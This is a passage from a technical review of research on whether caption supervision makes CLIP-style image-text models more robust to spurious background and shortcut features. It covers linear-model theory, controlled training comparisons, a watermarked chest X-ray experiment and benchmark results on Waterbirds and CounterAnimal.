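| Bicycle and "bicycle", 20% random captions | 0.800 ± 0.006 | 0.8000 ± 0.0006 |
| Bicycle and "free shipping", unrelated | 0.00 ± 0.01 | 0.000 ± 0.001 |
| Bicycle and "free shipping", linked in 20% of pairs | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.200 ± 0.001 |

A hundred times more data shrinks the accidental association to a tenth of its size, but the systematic association stays at 0.2 and its estimate becomes more precise.

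Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, give the price of random mismatch. They measure error as the angle between the feature directions the model learns and the true ones. If a share $\eta$ of the $n$ pairs match correctly, the error is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\eta\sqrt{n}}$$

Nakada and colleagues prove the upper bound, and Pareek and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so a better proof can't remove the dependence on $\eta$. To match a clean dataset, a developer needs $1/0.8^2 \approx 1.6$ times as many pairs when 20% of captions are random, and 100 times as many when 90% are. If the noise is random, this supports the claim by ALIGN's developers that scale can make up for it.

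Pareek and colleagues model each bad caption as an independent draw because, they argue, much of the mismatch in scraped data arises by chance. Parrot captions and the link between crime words and ethnicity are not random in this way. Their analysis of filtering with a model trained on part of the same data has the same limit. Such filtering reduces the error from random mismatch, but not from false associations that the filtering model has also learned.

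Even random mismatches average out only with enough data. Nakada and colleagues paired 500 images of handwritten digits with 500 of clothing, matching each digit to one type of garment. They deleted each correct pairing with some probability and added each wrong pairing with the same probability. At a probability of 0.1, about half of the resulting pairings were correct, and a model trained on them matched 68% of test images to the right class. At 0.2, it matched 63%. At 0.3, with about a fifth of pairings correct, it matched only 16%, compared with 10% for guessing.

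### A model in which CLIP learns the background

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) apply the linear loss to a systematic association to explain why CLIP models lost accuracy on CounterAnimal, their collection of animal photographs with common and uncommon backgrounds. One example is the polar bear, shown usually on snow and sometimes on grass.

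Their model reduces each example to two numbers, a true feature that describes the animal and a spurious feature that describes the background. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal odds, and the background $a$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The true feature is normally distributed with mean $y$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{t}$. The spurious feature is normally distributed with mean $\mu a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{s}$, so $\mu$ sets how strongly the background shows. The image and the caption are each a linear transformation of these two features plus noise. The caption therefore reflects the background as well as the animal, while the class descriptions used for zero-shot classification mention only the animal.

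Theorem 1 makes four assumptions:

- The true feature varies more than the spurious one, so $\sigma_{t} > \sigma_{s}$, and $\sigma_t$ stays roughly constant as $n$ grows.
- The correlation $p$ approaches 1 as $n$ grows.
- The images and texts have at least on the order of $n$ dimensions, so the model has room to fit every example.
- The background is strong: $\mu \geq (\sigma_{t}^2+2)/2$.

Then, with probability approaching 1, the error on images whose background contradicts the animal and the accuracy on images whose background agrees with it satisfy

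$$\mathrm{Err}_{a\neq y} \geq 1-\Phi(\kappa_1)-o(1), \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{a=y} \geq 1-\Phi(\kappa_2)-o(1)$$

$$\kappa_1=\frac{\sigma_{t}^2+2-2\mu p}{D}, \quad \kappa_2=\frac{-2\mu p-\sigma_{t}^2}{D}, \quad D=\sqrt{(1+\sigma_{t}^2)^2\sigma_{t}^2+(2\mu p-1)^2\sigma_{s}^2}$$

$\Phi(\kappa)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $\kappa$, and $o(1)$ is a term that vanishes as $n$ grows. In words, a model trained on enough pairs with a strong and nearly constant background gets most of the contradicting images wrong and most of the agreeing images right.

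With $\sigma_{t}^2 = 1$, $\mu = 2$, $\sigma_{s} = 0.5$ and $p = 0.95$, the background is strong enough, since $2 \geq 1.5$. Then $2\mu p = 3.8$ and $D = \sqrt{4 + 2.8^2 \times 0.25} \approx 2.44$. This gives $\kappa_1 = -0.8/2.44 \approx -0.33$, so the error is at least 62.8% on images where the background contradicts the animal, which is worse than random guessing. It also gives $\kappa_2 = -4.8/2.44 \approx -1.97$, so the accuracy is at least 97.5% on images where the two agree.

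These figures only illustrate the theorem, which concerns the limit of infinite data and a correlation approaching 1, and doesn't give an error for any particular dataset size. The proof also mistakenly uses $2\mu p - 1$ as the covariance of the two features. The definition of the data implies $\mu(2p-1)$, which equals the proof's value only when $\mu = 1$. Calculating directly from the definition gives an error of about 77% and an accuracy of about 99.5%, so the conclusion still holds and the effect is somewhat larger.

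The theorem covers only CLIP, so it can't show that captions are worse than labels. To compare them, Wang and colleagues built ColoredCOCO, a dataset of nine kinds of object on coloured backgrounds. Each kind appeared on its own colour 80% of the time in training, but on colours associated with the other kinds in the test. They fine-tuned two of OpenAI's CLIP models on captions naming only the object, captions naming both the object and the background colour, and plain labels.

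| Accuracy (%) | ResNet-50, usual colours | ResNet-50, changed colours | ViT-B/16, usual colours | ViT-B/16, changed colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 69.7 | 68.3 | 73.1 | 71.2 |
| Captions with object | 95.7 | 0.8 | 97.9 | 21.0 |
| Captions with object and colour | 94.1 | 0.2 | 97.1 | 1.7 |
| Labels only | 94.4 | 5.3 | 94.8 | 1.3 |

With nine classes, random guessing would score 11%. Most of the fine-tuned models score far below that, presumably because they predict the object that usually went with the colour. The change barely affected the same models before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning data created this shortcut. Captions did not consistently protect against it better than labels did, and naming the colour didn't help.

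Wang and colleagues also tested whether their result arose because CLIP's text encoder failed to understand the captions. They repeated the comparison on coloured digits with "perfect" captions, which are codes that state the digit and colour exactly. Captions and labels again gave nearly equal results. This check is less informative than it looks, because the codes let them implement the contrastive loss as two ordinary classification tasks, one for the digit and one for the colour.

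### A theory in which captions help

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, reached a much more favourable conclusion with the same loss and almost the same model. Wang and colleagues borrowed their setup. Xue and colleagues set the strength of the background to $\mu = 1$, equal to that of the true feature, and prove that CLIP gets 69% of the contradicting images right when $\sigma_{t} = 1$. They cite an earlier theorem showing that a classifier trained on labels gets at most a third of them right.

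The advantage comes from variety within a class. Cows differ in shape and colour, while grass looks much the same everywhere. A classifier trained on labels needs only to output "cow", and it can do that reliably from the grass. Contrastive training also requires the model to tell each photograph's caption from those of other cows, and the grass doesn't help with that. In the cross-covariance matrix, this variety raises the entry for the true feature from 1 to $1+\sigma_{t}^2$.

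One inequality reconciles the two theories. Working from the shared definition, CLIP does worse than chance on contradicting images when

$$\mu^2(2p-1) > 1+\sigma_{t}^2$$

The left side is the pull of the background and the right side is the pull of the animal. If $\mu = 1$, the left side can't exceed 1, so CLIP always beats chance. Keeping the other numbers from the example above, a stronger background reverses the result:

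| Strength of the background, $\mu$ | Accuracy, background agrees | Accuracy, background contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 97% | 49% |
| 2 | 99% | 23% |

Neither paper measures $\mu$ in real images. It probably varies between shortcuts, and an attacker can raise it, for instance by making a misleading feature larger.

Captions also have to describe details of the object. If they state only its category, as in "cow", CLIP's accuracy falls from 69% to chance. Describing variation in the background makes no difference in this theoretical model. Xue and colleagues found the same pattern with digits on coloured backgrounds, where captions had to specify the variant of the digit, and specifying the shade of the background had little effect.

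Their other model covers features that several classes share. Photographs of trees usually show green leaves, so a classifier trained on labels may treat green as a defining feature of trees. Photographs of wolves sometimes have bare trees in the background, and if the captions mention those trees, CLIP can learn that trees needn't be green. The model has $m$ pairs of classes. Each class has a spurious feature $\alpha$ times as strong as its true one, and features appear at a fraction $\beta$ of their usual strength in images of other classes. For $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = 1/3$, a classifier trained on labels reaches at most 60% accuracy when the correlation no longer holds, while CLIP can reach 100%.

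Reaching 100% accuracy takes a very broad dataset, though. With those values, the theorem's condition requires more than 1,792 pairs of classes, or over 3,500 classes, even if captions mention everything in the image. With 5,000 pairs, captions must mention each secondary feature at least 36% of the time, and below that threshold accuracy is no better than 50%. Web data is broad enough, but many alt-texts name only one thing or nothing visible, and under the theorem, captions that only repeat the label have no advantage over labels.

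### Whether the caption names the background

Captions reflect the background both in Wang and colleagues' model and in the first of Xue and colleagues' models, so the disagreement between the two theories doesn't come from whether captions name the background. The linear loss also shows why naming the background gives so little protection. A class description such as "a photo of a cow" mentions only the animal, so its score uses only the matrix entries that link image features to the word for the animal. One of those entries links grass in the image to "cow" in the text. Adding "on grass" to the captions changes other entries but leaves that one unchanged, which fits the ColoredCOCO result.

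Captions that describe the background weaken false associations about the things in it. The caption "A wolf under a bare tree" weakens the link between trees and green leaves, but not a link between wolves and snow. To weaken that one, the dataset needs images of wolves in other settings, with captions that mention them.

Captions can also name the background instead of the object. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, assuming that the pretraining data contain the same spurious correlation as the model's later task. Each caption describes either the label or the background, never both. If 95% of waterbirds appear over water, and 95% of the pictures over water show waterbirds, then "waterbird" and "water" apply to nearly the same images. When the true feature is noisy, the solution that minimizes their version of the contrastive loss gives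 the two texts identical embeddings and bases each image's embedding mostly on the background.

The model then gives the same output for "is this a waterbird?" and "is this water?" on every image. For a waterbird over land, one of those outputs must be wrong, and because the model relies on the background, it misclassifies the bird. Setlur and colleagues prove that accuracy on the worst group is below chance even with unlimited pretraining data, while the model identifies the background almost perfectly. Their main theorem uses embeddings with only two entries, which makes the descriptions hard to keep distinct, but they prove more general versions in an appendix.

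Released CLIP models show a milder form of this. On Waterbirds, Setlur and colleagues measured CLIP's worst-group accuracy at 59% for identifying the type of bird and 91% for identifying the background. The theory correctly predicts which task is harder but overstates the failure, since 59% is above chance. CLIP's real captions often describe both the bird and its surroundings, and its training data include many waterbird images that weren't composed for a benchmark.

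### What linear models leave out

A linear encoder is given the animal and the background as numerical inputs, but a real network has to learn to extract both from pixels, and some features are much easier to learn than others. The theory therefore can't predict which shortcuts a network will find. For example, learning the shortcut in parrot captions requires recognizing text in the image, which no linear function of the pixels can do.

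The simplified loss also gives every pair the same weight throughout training. In CLIP's actual loss, pairs that the model already matches well affect training less, so ordinary photos of polar bears on snow soon have little influence and the rare photo of a bear on grass has more. Nakada and colleagues show that each training step still follows a cross-covariance matrix, but its weights change as the model learns. The changing weights could help a model unlearn a shortcut or lead it to memorise the exceptions. *On the Importance of Contrastive Loss in Multimodal Learning* (2023) notes that CLIP's scaling of embeddings to length one matters a great deal in practice, but theorists seldom include it because dividing by the length complicates the mathematics.

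Xue and colleagues tested their conclusions on real captions from MS-COCO, whose captions are hand-written, and Conceptual Captions. At a given accuracy on ordinary images, contrastive training did better than training on labels on shifted versions of ImageNet, and replacing the captions with labels removed some of the benefit. But for these comparisons they trained only a small network on top of frozen, pretrained encoders. The contrastive models were also less accurate on ordinary images, so the two methods had similar accuracy on the shifted ones.

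*On the Generalization of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2023) makes the opposite simplification by assuming that networks can represent any feature. In its theory, captions help to the extent that they reduce labelling errors. The paper uses this to explain why one MS-COCO pair can be as useful as five pairs captioned by Flickr users. The theory's guarantee covers classifiers trained afterwards on labelled images, so it doesn't address zero-shot classification when a correlation no longer holds.

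For security, the theory's most serious gap is its treatment of rare examples. Five planted pairs among five million change an entry of the cross-covariance matrix by about one part in a million, assuming features of ordinary size, so they would barely change a linear model. Yet Carlini and Terzis found that a handful can be enough to plant a false label in a real model. Averages explain how a model learns associations that are common on the web, but a network can also memorise a few unusual examples.

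## Training experiments that separate the effect of the data from the effect of the captions

Theory does not settle whether captions protect a model from false associations, because the answer depends on quantities that nobody has measured in real images. To study the question experimentally, researchers train two models, changing only one factor between them, and test both on images unlike the training data.

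Many of these experiments try to explain why OpenAI's CLIP models lose less accuracy than ImageNet classifiers on new test sets. ImageNet classifiers typically lose about 12 percentage points on ImageNetV2, a test set made by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure, while CLIP models lose about 6. CLIP models also do better on ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches), ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions) and ObjectNet (objects on unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles). Captions seemed a likely reason, since models trained on captions were the first to make large gains on these tests.

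### The same photographs with captions and with labels

Fang and colleagues tested this with ImageNet-Captions, which pairs ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr text. They recovered the text using the image web addresses listed in an older release of ImageNet. The text for 94% of the photographs contains the class name, often alongside a lot of irrelevant material.

The same image network, a ResNet-50, was trained both contrastively on the text and as an ordinary classifier on the labels. Captions made from the labels were also tried.

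| What the network learned from | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Flickr title, description and tags | 31.5% |
| "A photo of a" plus the class name, then the Flickr text | 34.7% |
| "A photo of a" plus the class name only | 50.5% |
| Class labels, no text | 48.7% |

The model scored 19 points lower when trained on real captions than on captions that only name the class, but its effective robustness, meaning its accuracy on shifted images beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts, was almost the same. On most of the shifted test sets, models trained on captions and models trained on labels followed the same trend, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) also finds that CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions are not robust to these shifts, while those trained on large web datasets are.

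Half a million captions may be too few for language to improve robustness, so Fang and colleagues repeated the training with a text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. This raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

They then tried the reverse, using web images with very little language. YFCC-15M has 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. They took a network pretrained on the images alone with SimCLR, a contrastive method that matches two altered versions of the same picture. They trained it further as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. CLIP, trained on all the pairs, scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so both models kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy. The experiment shows that a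 simple search for class names can replace the text encoder with little loss of accuracy. It doesn't eliminate noisy captions, because the classifier's labels still came from web text.

The evidence also went against the other possible explanations for CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred ways of wording the class descriptions, and none improved effective robustness beyond what lower accuracy would explain. Several image-only contrastive methods trained on ImageNet had little or no effective robustness. Earlier studies had found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which is evidence against dataset size as the cause. Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from which images it trains on. Captions help indirectly, by letting developers use varied images that nobody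 has labelled.

Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) report a compatible result in *Caption supervision enables robust learners*. They labeled images by scanning the captions for class names, then trained ordinary classifiers on those labels. Some of these classifiers were more robust than vision-language models trained on the same data.

### When captions help and when they hurt

Most web images have no labels, so the practical alternative to training on captions is often to train on images alone. In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) therefore compared CLIP, which trains on images and captions, with SimCLR, which trains only on images. They used the same images, image network and image alterations for both methods. They then froze each trained network, fitted a linear classifier on top for each of 12 recognition tasks, and averaged the accuracies.

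| Each image matched to | MS-COCO, 120,000 images | Conceptual Captions, 100,000 | YFCC, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An altered copy (SimCLR) | 56.0% | 55.9% | 55.5% |
| Its original caption | 57.5% | 53.1% | 34.7% |
| One caption written by a model | – | 53.7% | 54.8% |
| One of five captions, picked at random each time | 61.3% | 57.8% | 58.8% |

In the last row, people wrote the MS-COCO captions and a captioning model called BLIP wrote the others.

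SimCLR does about equally well on all three sets, so their images are about equally useful. The differences in the second row must come mainly from the captions. Using Flickr users' text lowered the score by 21 points compared with using no text, and replacing it with BLIP's captions recovered nearly all of those points. This is strong evidence that noisy captions can do damage by themselves, although BLIP also brings in knowledge from its own training data.

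More data offsets the damage from noisy captions. Captions began to help at roughly 50,000 pairs for MS-COCO, 200,000 for Conceptual Captions and 500,000 for YFCC. With 500,000 YFCC pairs, CLIP reached 58.8% and SimCLR 55.4%. This fits the theoretical result that random mismatches between images and captions raise the number of pairs a model needs.

Accurate captions can also teach a model less when they leave out objects or vary in wording. Santurkar and colleagues generated accurate captions from MS-COCO's object labels. The average was 59.2% when the captions named every object and always used the same word for each. It fell to 57.7% when each caption named only some of the objects, and to 56.6% when the wording also varied.

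Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* that less descriptive captions also make a model favour common classes. They measured the correlation between how many training images each class has and how often a model predicts that class. On ImageNet-Captions, more descriptive text weakened this correlation and raised accuracy.

But even a CLIP model trained on bare class names was less biased than a classifier trained on labels, so language can't be the whole explanation. A batch of 1,024 pairs contains only about 600 of the 1,000 classes, so at each step a rare class competes with fewer common ones. Wen and colleagues reproduced this in an ordinary classifier by limiting it to a random subset of classes at each step, and its bias fell to about the level of that CLIP model. Some of the apparent benefit of captions therefore comes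 from how contrastive training groups its examples.

In training sets of about 450,000 LAION web images, the extreme imbalance between classes made models more biased, while greater variety within each class made them less biased.

### Web images without captions

If the images matter most, a model trained on web images alone should do about as well as CLIP. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* tests this by training image-only models, called Web-DINO, on 2 billion images from MetaCLIP, and CLIP models on the same images with their captions. Both kinds of model range from 1 to 7 billion parameters. The paper compares them by connecting each image network to a language model and scoring the answers to questions about pictures on 16 benchmarks.

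At smaller model sizes, CLIP did better on average than Web-DINO, but it largely stopped improving at about 3 billion parameters, and Web-DINO overtook it at 5 billion. Image-only models trained on ImageNet did worse and gained nothing from extra parameters. ImageNet is both less varied and far smaller than the web data, so this last comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of dataset size.

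CLIP's clearest advantage was in reading charts and printed text. The researchers tried to close the gap by selecting images. The table gives results for models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on 2 billion examples, with repeats where the selection was smaller.

| Training data | Share of the images | Average score | Charts and printed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with captions (CLIP) | 100% | 53.0 | 36.1 |
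| Images alone | 100% | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Images alone, only those containing text | 50.3% | 53.4 | 33.2 |
| Images alone, only charts, tables and documents | 1.3% | 53.7 | 40.4 |

So a network can learn to read without any captions, including parrot captions. Parrot captions may still teach a model to treat printed words as the description of the whole image, a tendency that typographic attacks exploit. Answering questions about charts doesn't test for this tendency.

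Language also affected these experiments indirectly. MetaCLIP's developers had used captions to select the original images, and a vision-language model then picked out the ones containing text. Image-only networks also can't do zero-shot classification until someone connects them to language. That step requires text, and using web captions could reintroduce their associations.

In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller comparison that gives more direct evidence on robustness. They trained CLIP and DINO, an image-only method, on the same 10 million images from DataComp, with the same network and training schedule. With a linear classifier on top, CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, and DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%. Both scored about 13 points lower on ImageNetV2, which agrees with the result from ImageNet-Captions.

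The two networks had nevertheless learned different features. Liu and colleagues looked for pairs of images that one network placed close together and the other far apart. CLIP tended to group images that showed the same kind of object or contained the same printed words, while DINO grouped images by colour and style. CLIP was 21 points better at telling car models apart and 9 points better on bird species. When connected to a language model, CLIP scored 47.5% on two text-reading benchmarks and DINO scored 40.0%, but they performed about equally on most other tasks.

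Captions made the model more responsive to printed words, which an attacker can easily add. For security, this difference matters more than the similar losses on ImageNetV2. DINO's attention to colour and style could also be a weakness. Neither Liu and colleagues' experiments nor the Web-DINO experiments included attempts to fool the models.

### What web images contribute

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models on six web sources and found that none was best on every test. The sources were YFCC, LAION, Conceptual 12M, Reddit posts, Shutterstock's stock photographs and Wikipedia. Most had 12 to 15 million image-text pairs, and Wikipedia had 5 million. All six gave the same trend on ImageNetV2, but Shutterstock was best for sketches, Reddit was best for ObjectNet, and LAION, Conceptual 12M and Shutterstock led on renditions. Wikipedia's careful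 editing gave it no consistent advantage.

Combining two data sources produced effective robustness between the levels of the individual sources. A model trained on 7.5 million pairs each from YFCC and LAION fell between models trained on 15 million pairs from either one, and so did a model trained on all 30 million pairs. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the proportions, effective robustness moved smoothly from one source's level to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models had much the same effect.

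This is roughly what the linear theory predicts, since mixing datasets averages their associations. Adding a cleaner source should dilute a shortcut without removing it, though Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure any particular shortcut. The sources also differ in both images and caption style, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Another possibility is that web datasets contain images like those in the tests. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this by retraining CLIP without such images. They started with 200 million deduplicated LAION pairs and added ImageNet's training images with template captions. For each test image, they used an existing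 CLIP model's embeddings to find the closest match in ImageNet's training set. They then deleted every image in the combined training set that was more similar to the test image than that match was.

Removing close matches to the ImageNet-Sketch test images took 8.3 million images out of the training data, and CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary ImageNet classifier with the same accuracy on standard images would score about 14% on the sketches. Close matches therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues attributed the rest to the scale and diversity of the data.

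A year later, several of the same researchers challenged that conclusion. The first experiment had removed sketches that closely resembled test images but left in many others. In Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, they removed the whole style. They sorted 19,000 random LAION images by hand into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases, and used most of them to train classifiers to sort the rest. With strict thresholds, the classifiers picked out 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. The researchers also found that at least 6.4% of the images left by the earlier experiment were renditions.

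Researchers trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million image-text pairs. They tested it on photographs and renditions after removing images of the wrong style from the test sets.

| Training set | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random LAION pairs | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

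Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. The training set in the last row differs from the first only in having renditions in place of some photographs, which confirms that their absence caused the drop. CLIP's accuracy on sketches therefore comes largely from the sketches in its training data. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million pairs, so more photographs of the same kind would probably not recover the lost accuracy.

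On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which consist mainly of photographs, the model trained only on photographs still matched the effective robustness of models trained on ordinary LAION data. Variety among the photographs may explain this, but the experiment doesn't show what kind of variety.

Comparisons between models trained on different images also depend on the choice of baseline. Effective robustness uses ImageNet accuracy as its baseline, which suits models trained on ImageNet better than models trained on LAION. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) proposes predicting the shifted accuracy from several standard test sets that together cover the models' training data. For CLIP, these predictions are usually more accurate than predictions from ImageNet alone, so using a single baseline can distort how large CLIP's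 advantage appears. Comparing captions with labels on ImageNet-Captions avoids much of this problem because both kinds of model are trained on the same images.

### A planted shortcut

Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, controlled a particular false association by planting it in the training images, which none of the previous experiments did. They used about 228,000 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports and labels for five conditions, and assigned each condition a symbol to stamp on the image as a watermark. In training, 81% of the X-rays carried the symbols of the conditions the patient had, 9% carried the symbols of the conditions the patient didn't have, and 10% had no symbols.

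They trained one network on the labels and another on the reports, in the style of CLIP. Both started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They then trained each network further on about 2,200 labelled X-rays without watermarks from another collection. The table shows the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means the model almost always ranks the two patients in the wrong order.

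| Network trained on watermarked X-rays | No watermarks | Watermarks agree with the condition | Watermarks contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Reports | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| Labels, then clean X-rays | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| Reports, then clean X-rays | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

The network trained on labels followed the watermark almost perfectly, and further training on clean images barely helped. The network trained on reports recovered much better. Palepu and Beam suggest that a detailed report gives the network more to match than a yes-or-no label does, so the network relies less on the watermark. This resembles the theoretical argument that captions help when they describe how members of a class differ.

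The improvement from 0.012 to 0.648 probably overstates the effect of the text. Before the training on clean X-rays, the report-trained network scored 0.165, so it too relied heavily on the watermark. It then received a new output layer trained only on clean X-rays, while the label-trained network kept the output layer it had learned with the watermarks. The report-trained network had also been trained to match two altered versions of the same X-ray, a task that doesn't involve language. A fairer comparison would give both networks a new output layer and the same image-matching training.

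Radiologists' reports are also much better captions than most alt-text. They describe the medical findings in detail and never mention the watermarks, which Palepu and Beam added later, whereas parrot captions repeat what is printed on the image. In the ColoredCOCO experiment with coloured backgrounds, captions did not consistently protect against the shortcut better than labels did. Good captions can apparently weaken a shortcut, but there is little reason to expect typical web text to do so.

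### Natural shifts and attackers

Since an attacker can choose the worst image available, robustness to attack needs its own measure. Let $D_1$ be the standard test images and $D_2$ the shifted ones, each with a true label $y$. Let $A(x)$ be all the versions of image $x$ that an attacker could produce without changing what it shows, including $x$ itself. Then

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_2}\big[f(x)=y\big]$$

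$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{attack}}(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D_1}\big[f(x')=y \text{ for every } x'\in A(x)\big]$$

A model that correctly classifies 750 of 1,000 standard images and 750 of 1,000 shifted ones is perfectly robust by the usual measure. But if adding a printed word to the picture would change its answer on 700 of the 750 standard images it gets right, its accuracy under attack is at most 5%. The natural-shift test would not detect this weakness unless its images happened to contain misleading words.

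A model that is robust to natural shifts may not be robust even to ordinary image damage. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (2022) compares released models by the share of their ImageNet accuracy that they keep on other test sets. OpenAI's large CLIP model kept 94% on natural shifts but only 68% on artificial ones such as blur, noise and compression. EfficientNet-L2-NS, a classifier trained without captions, kept 81% on natural shifts and 82% on artificial ones. Three models, all trained on captions, kept at least 90% on natural shifts, but no model did so on artificial shifts. Because these models differ in many ways besides captions, the comparison can't establish why CLIP did better than EfficientNet on natural shifts but worse on artificial ones. Blur and noise also aren't attacks, and the analysis explicitly leaves adversarial robustness to later work.

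The X-ray experiment comes closest to an attack, because Palepu and Beam chose test images that contradicted a shortcut they knew about. On unmarked X-rays, the label-trained network that had learned from watermarked images scored 0.872 and a network trained without watermarks scored 0.866, so an ordinary test would have shown little difference between them. When the watermarks contradicted the condition, the first network scored 0.001 and the second 0.865.

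## Tests of released models on misleading backgrounds and groups

Palepu and Beam knew which shortcut to test for because they had planted it. Researchers testing released CLIP models have to either guess a shortcut and build test images around it, or look for settings where a model fails and build the test from those. Both methods have shown CLIP models relying on backgrounds, but the results conflict on whether ImageNet classifiers do so less and on whether larger models or datasets help.

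### Birds over the wrong background

The Waterbirds dataset, made by pasting birds over water or land, tests for a suspected shortcut, which is classifying a bird by its background. In *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022) used it to test their own CLIP model and a modified version called CLIPpy. Neither model was trained on Waterbirds images.

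| Accuracy | Over water | Over land |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, waterbirds | 80.2% | 48.1% |
| CLIP, landbirds | 38.8% | 71.7% |
| CLIPpy, waterbirds | 76.9% | 74.9% |
| CLIPpy, landbirds | 80.0% | 84.1% |

The CLIP model lost about 32 points on each kind of bird when the background didn't match the bird, and OpenAI's released CLIP showed a similar pattern. CLIPpy lost only 2 to 4 points, although it also learned from web captions with a contrastive loss.

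CLIPpy differs from CLIP mainly in how its image network summarises a picture. Both models compute features for each small patch, but CLIP then blends information from all the patches into one summary, while CLIPpy takes the highest value of each feature across the patches. Ranasinghe and colleagues suggest that each training step then adjusts only a few locations, so the model learns to tie a word to the object's location. CLIPpy also starts from networks already trained on other images and text, so it isn't clear how much each change contributes. Still, the result shows that web captions alone don't determine how much a model relies on the background.

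Other measurements of CLIP on Waterbirds vary with the network and the wording of the class descriptions. Setlur and colleagues found a worst-group accuracy of 59%. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives 44.9% for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network, with an average of 90.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on Waterbirds raised the worst-group accuracy only to 54.4%. The method in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) raised it to 77.5%, with an average of 84.7%. This method adds terms to the loss that separate the bird from its background, so someone must first identify the background as the problem.

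### Animals in uncommon places

Waterbirds images are composites, so some of the failures could come from their odd appearance. CounterAnimal uses real photographs. To build it, Wang and colleagues took animal names from ImageNet's list of classes and downloaded the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They removed photographs that were mislabelled, damaged or ambiguous, and those where the animal was largely hidden or didn't fill most of the frame. They sorted the rest by hand into 14 kinds of background, such as water, snow, grass, sky and tree.

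They chose the test's backgrounds by running a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, with ViT-B/32 as its image network. (ViT-B/32 is a base-size vision transformer that divides images into patches 32 pixels wide.) The model had to pick each animal's name out of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy on it varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. Photographs with the background that gave the highest accuracy became the animal's "easy" group, and those with the background that gave the lowest became its "hard" group. The resulting dataset has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

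| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | Snow | 97.6% | Grass | 70.9% |
| Black swan | Water | 93.6% | Earth | 68.9% |
| Flamingo | Water | 79.7% | Sky | 55.5% |
| Vulture | Sky | 87.8% | Tree | 41.8% |
| Dung beetle | Earth | 56.9% | Human hand | 17.0% |

To see whether the easy backgrounds are also the more common ones in web data, Wang and colleagues used a LAION-5B search tool to find the 100 images that best matched each animal's name, then counted how many showed each background. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals in their table, the hard one for seven, and the two tied for one. This fits the idea that CLIP learned the backgrounds from its data. But the tool returns only the closest matches, so the counts may partly reflect which pictures rank highest for "polar bear" rather than where polar bears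 usually appear in the dataset.

Every other CLIP model in the study also did worse on the hard photographs on average. The fairest comparison with ImageNet classifiers uses the same image network, here ViT-B/16:

| Training data for ViT-B/16 | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| DataComp-1B | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 |
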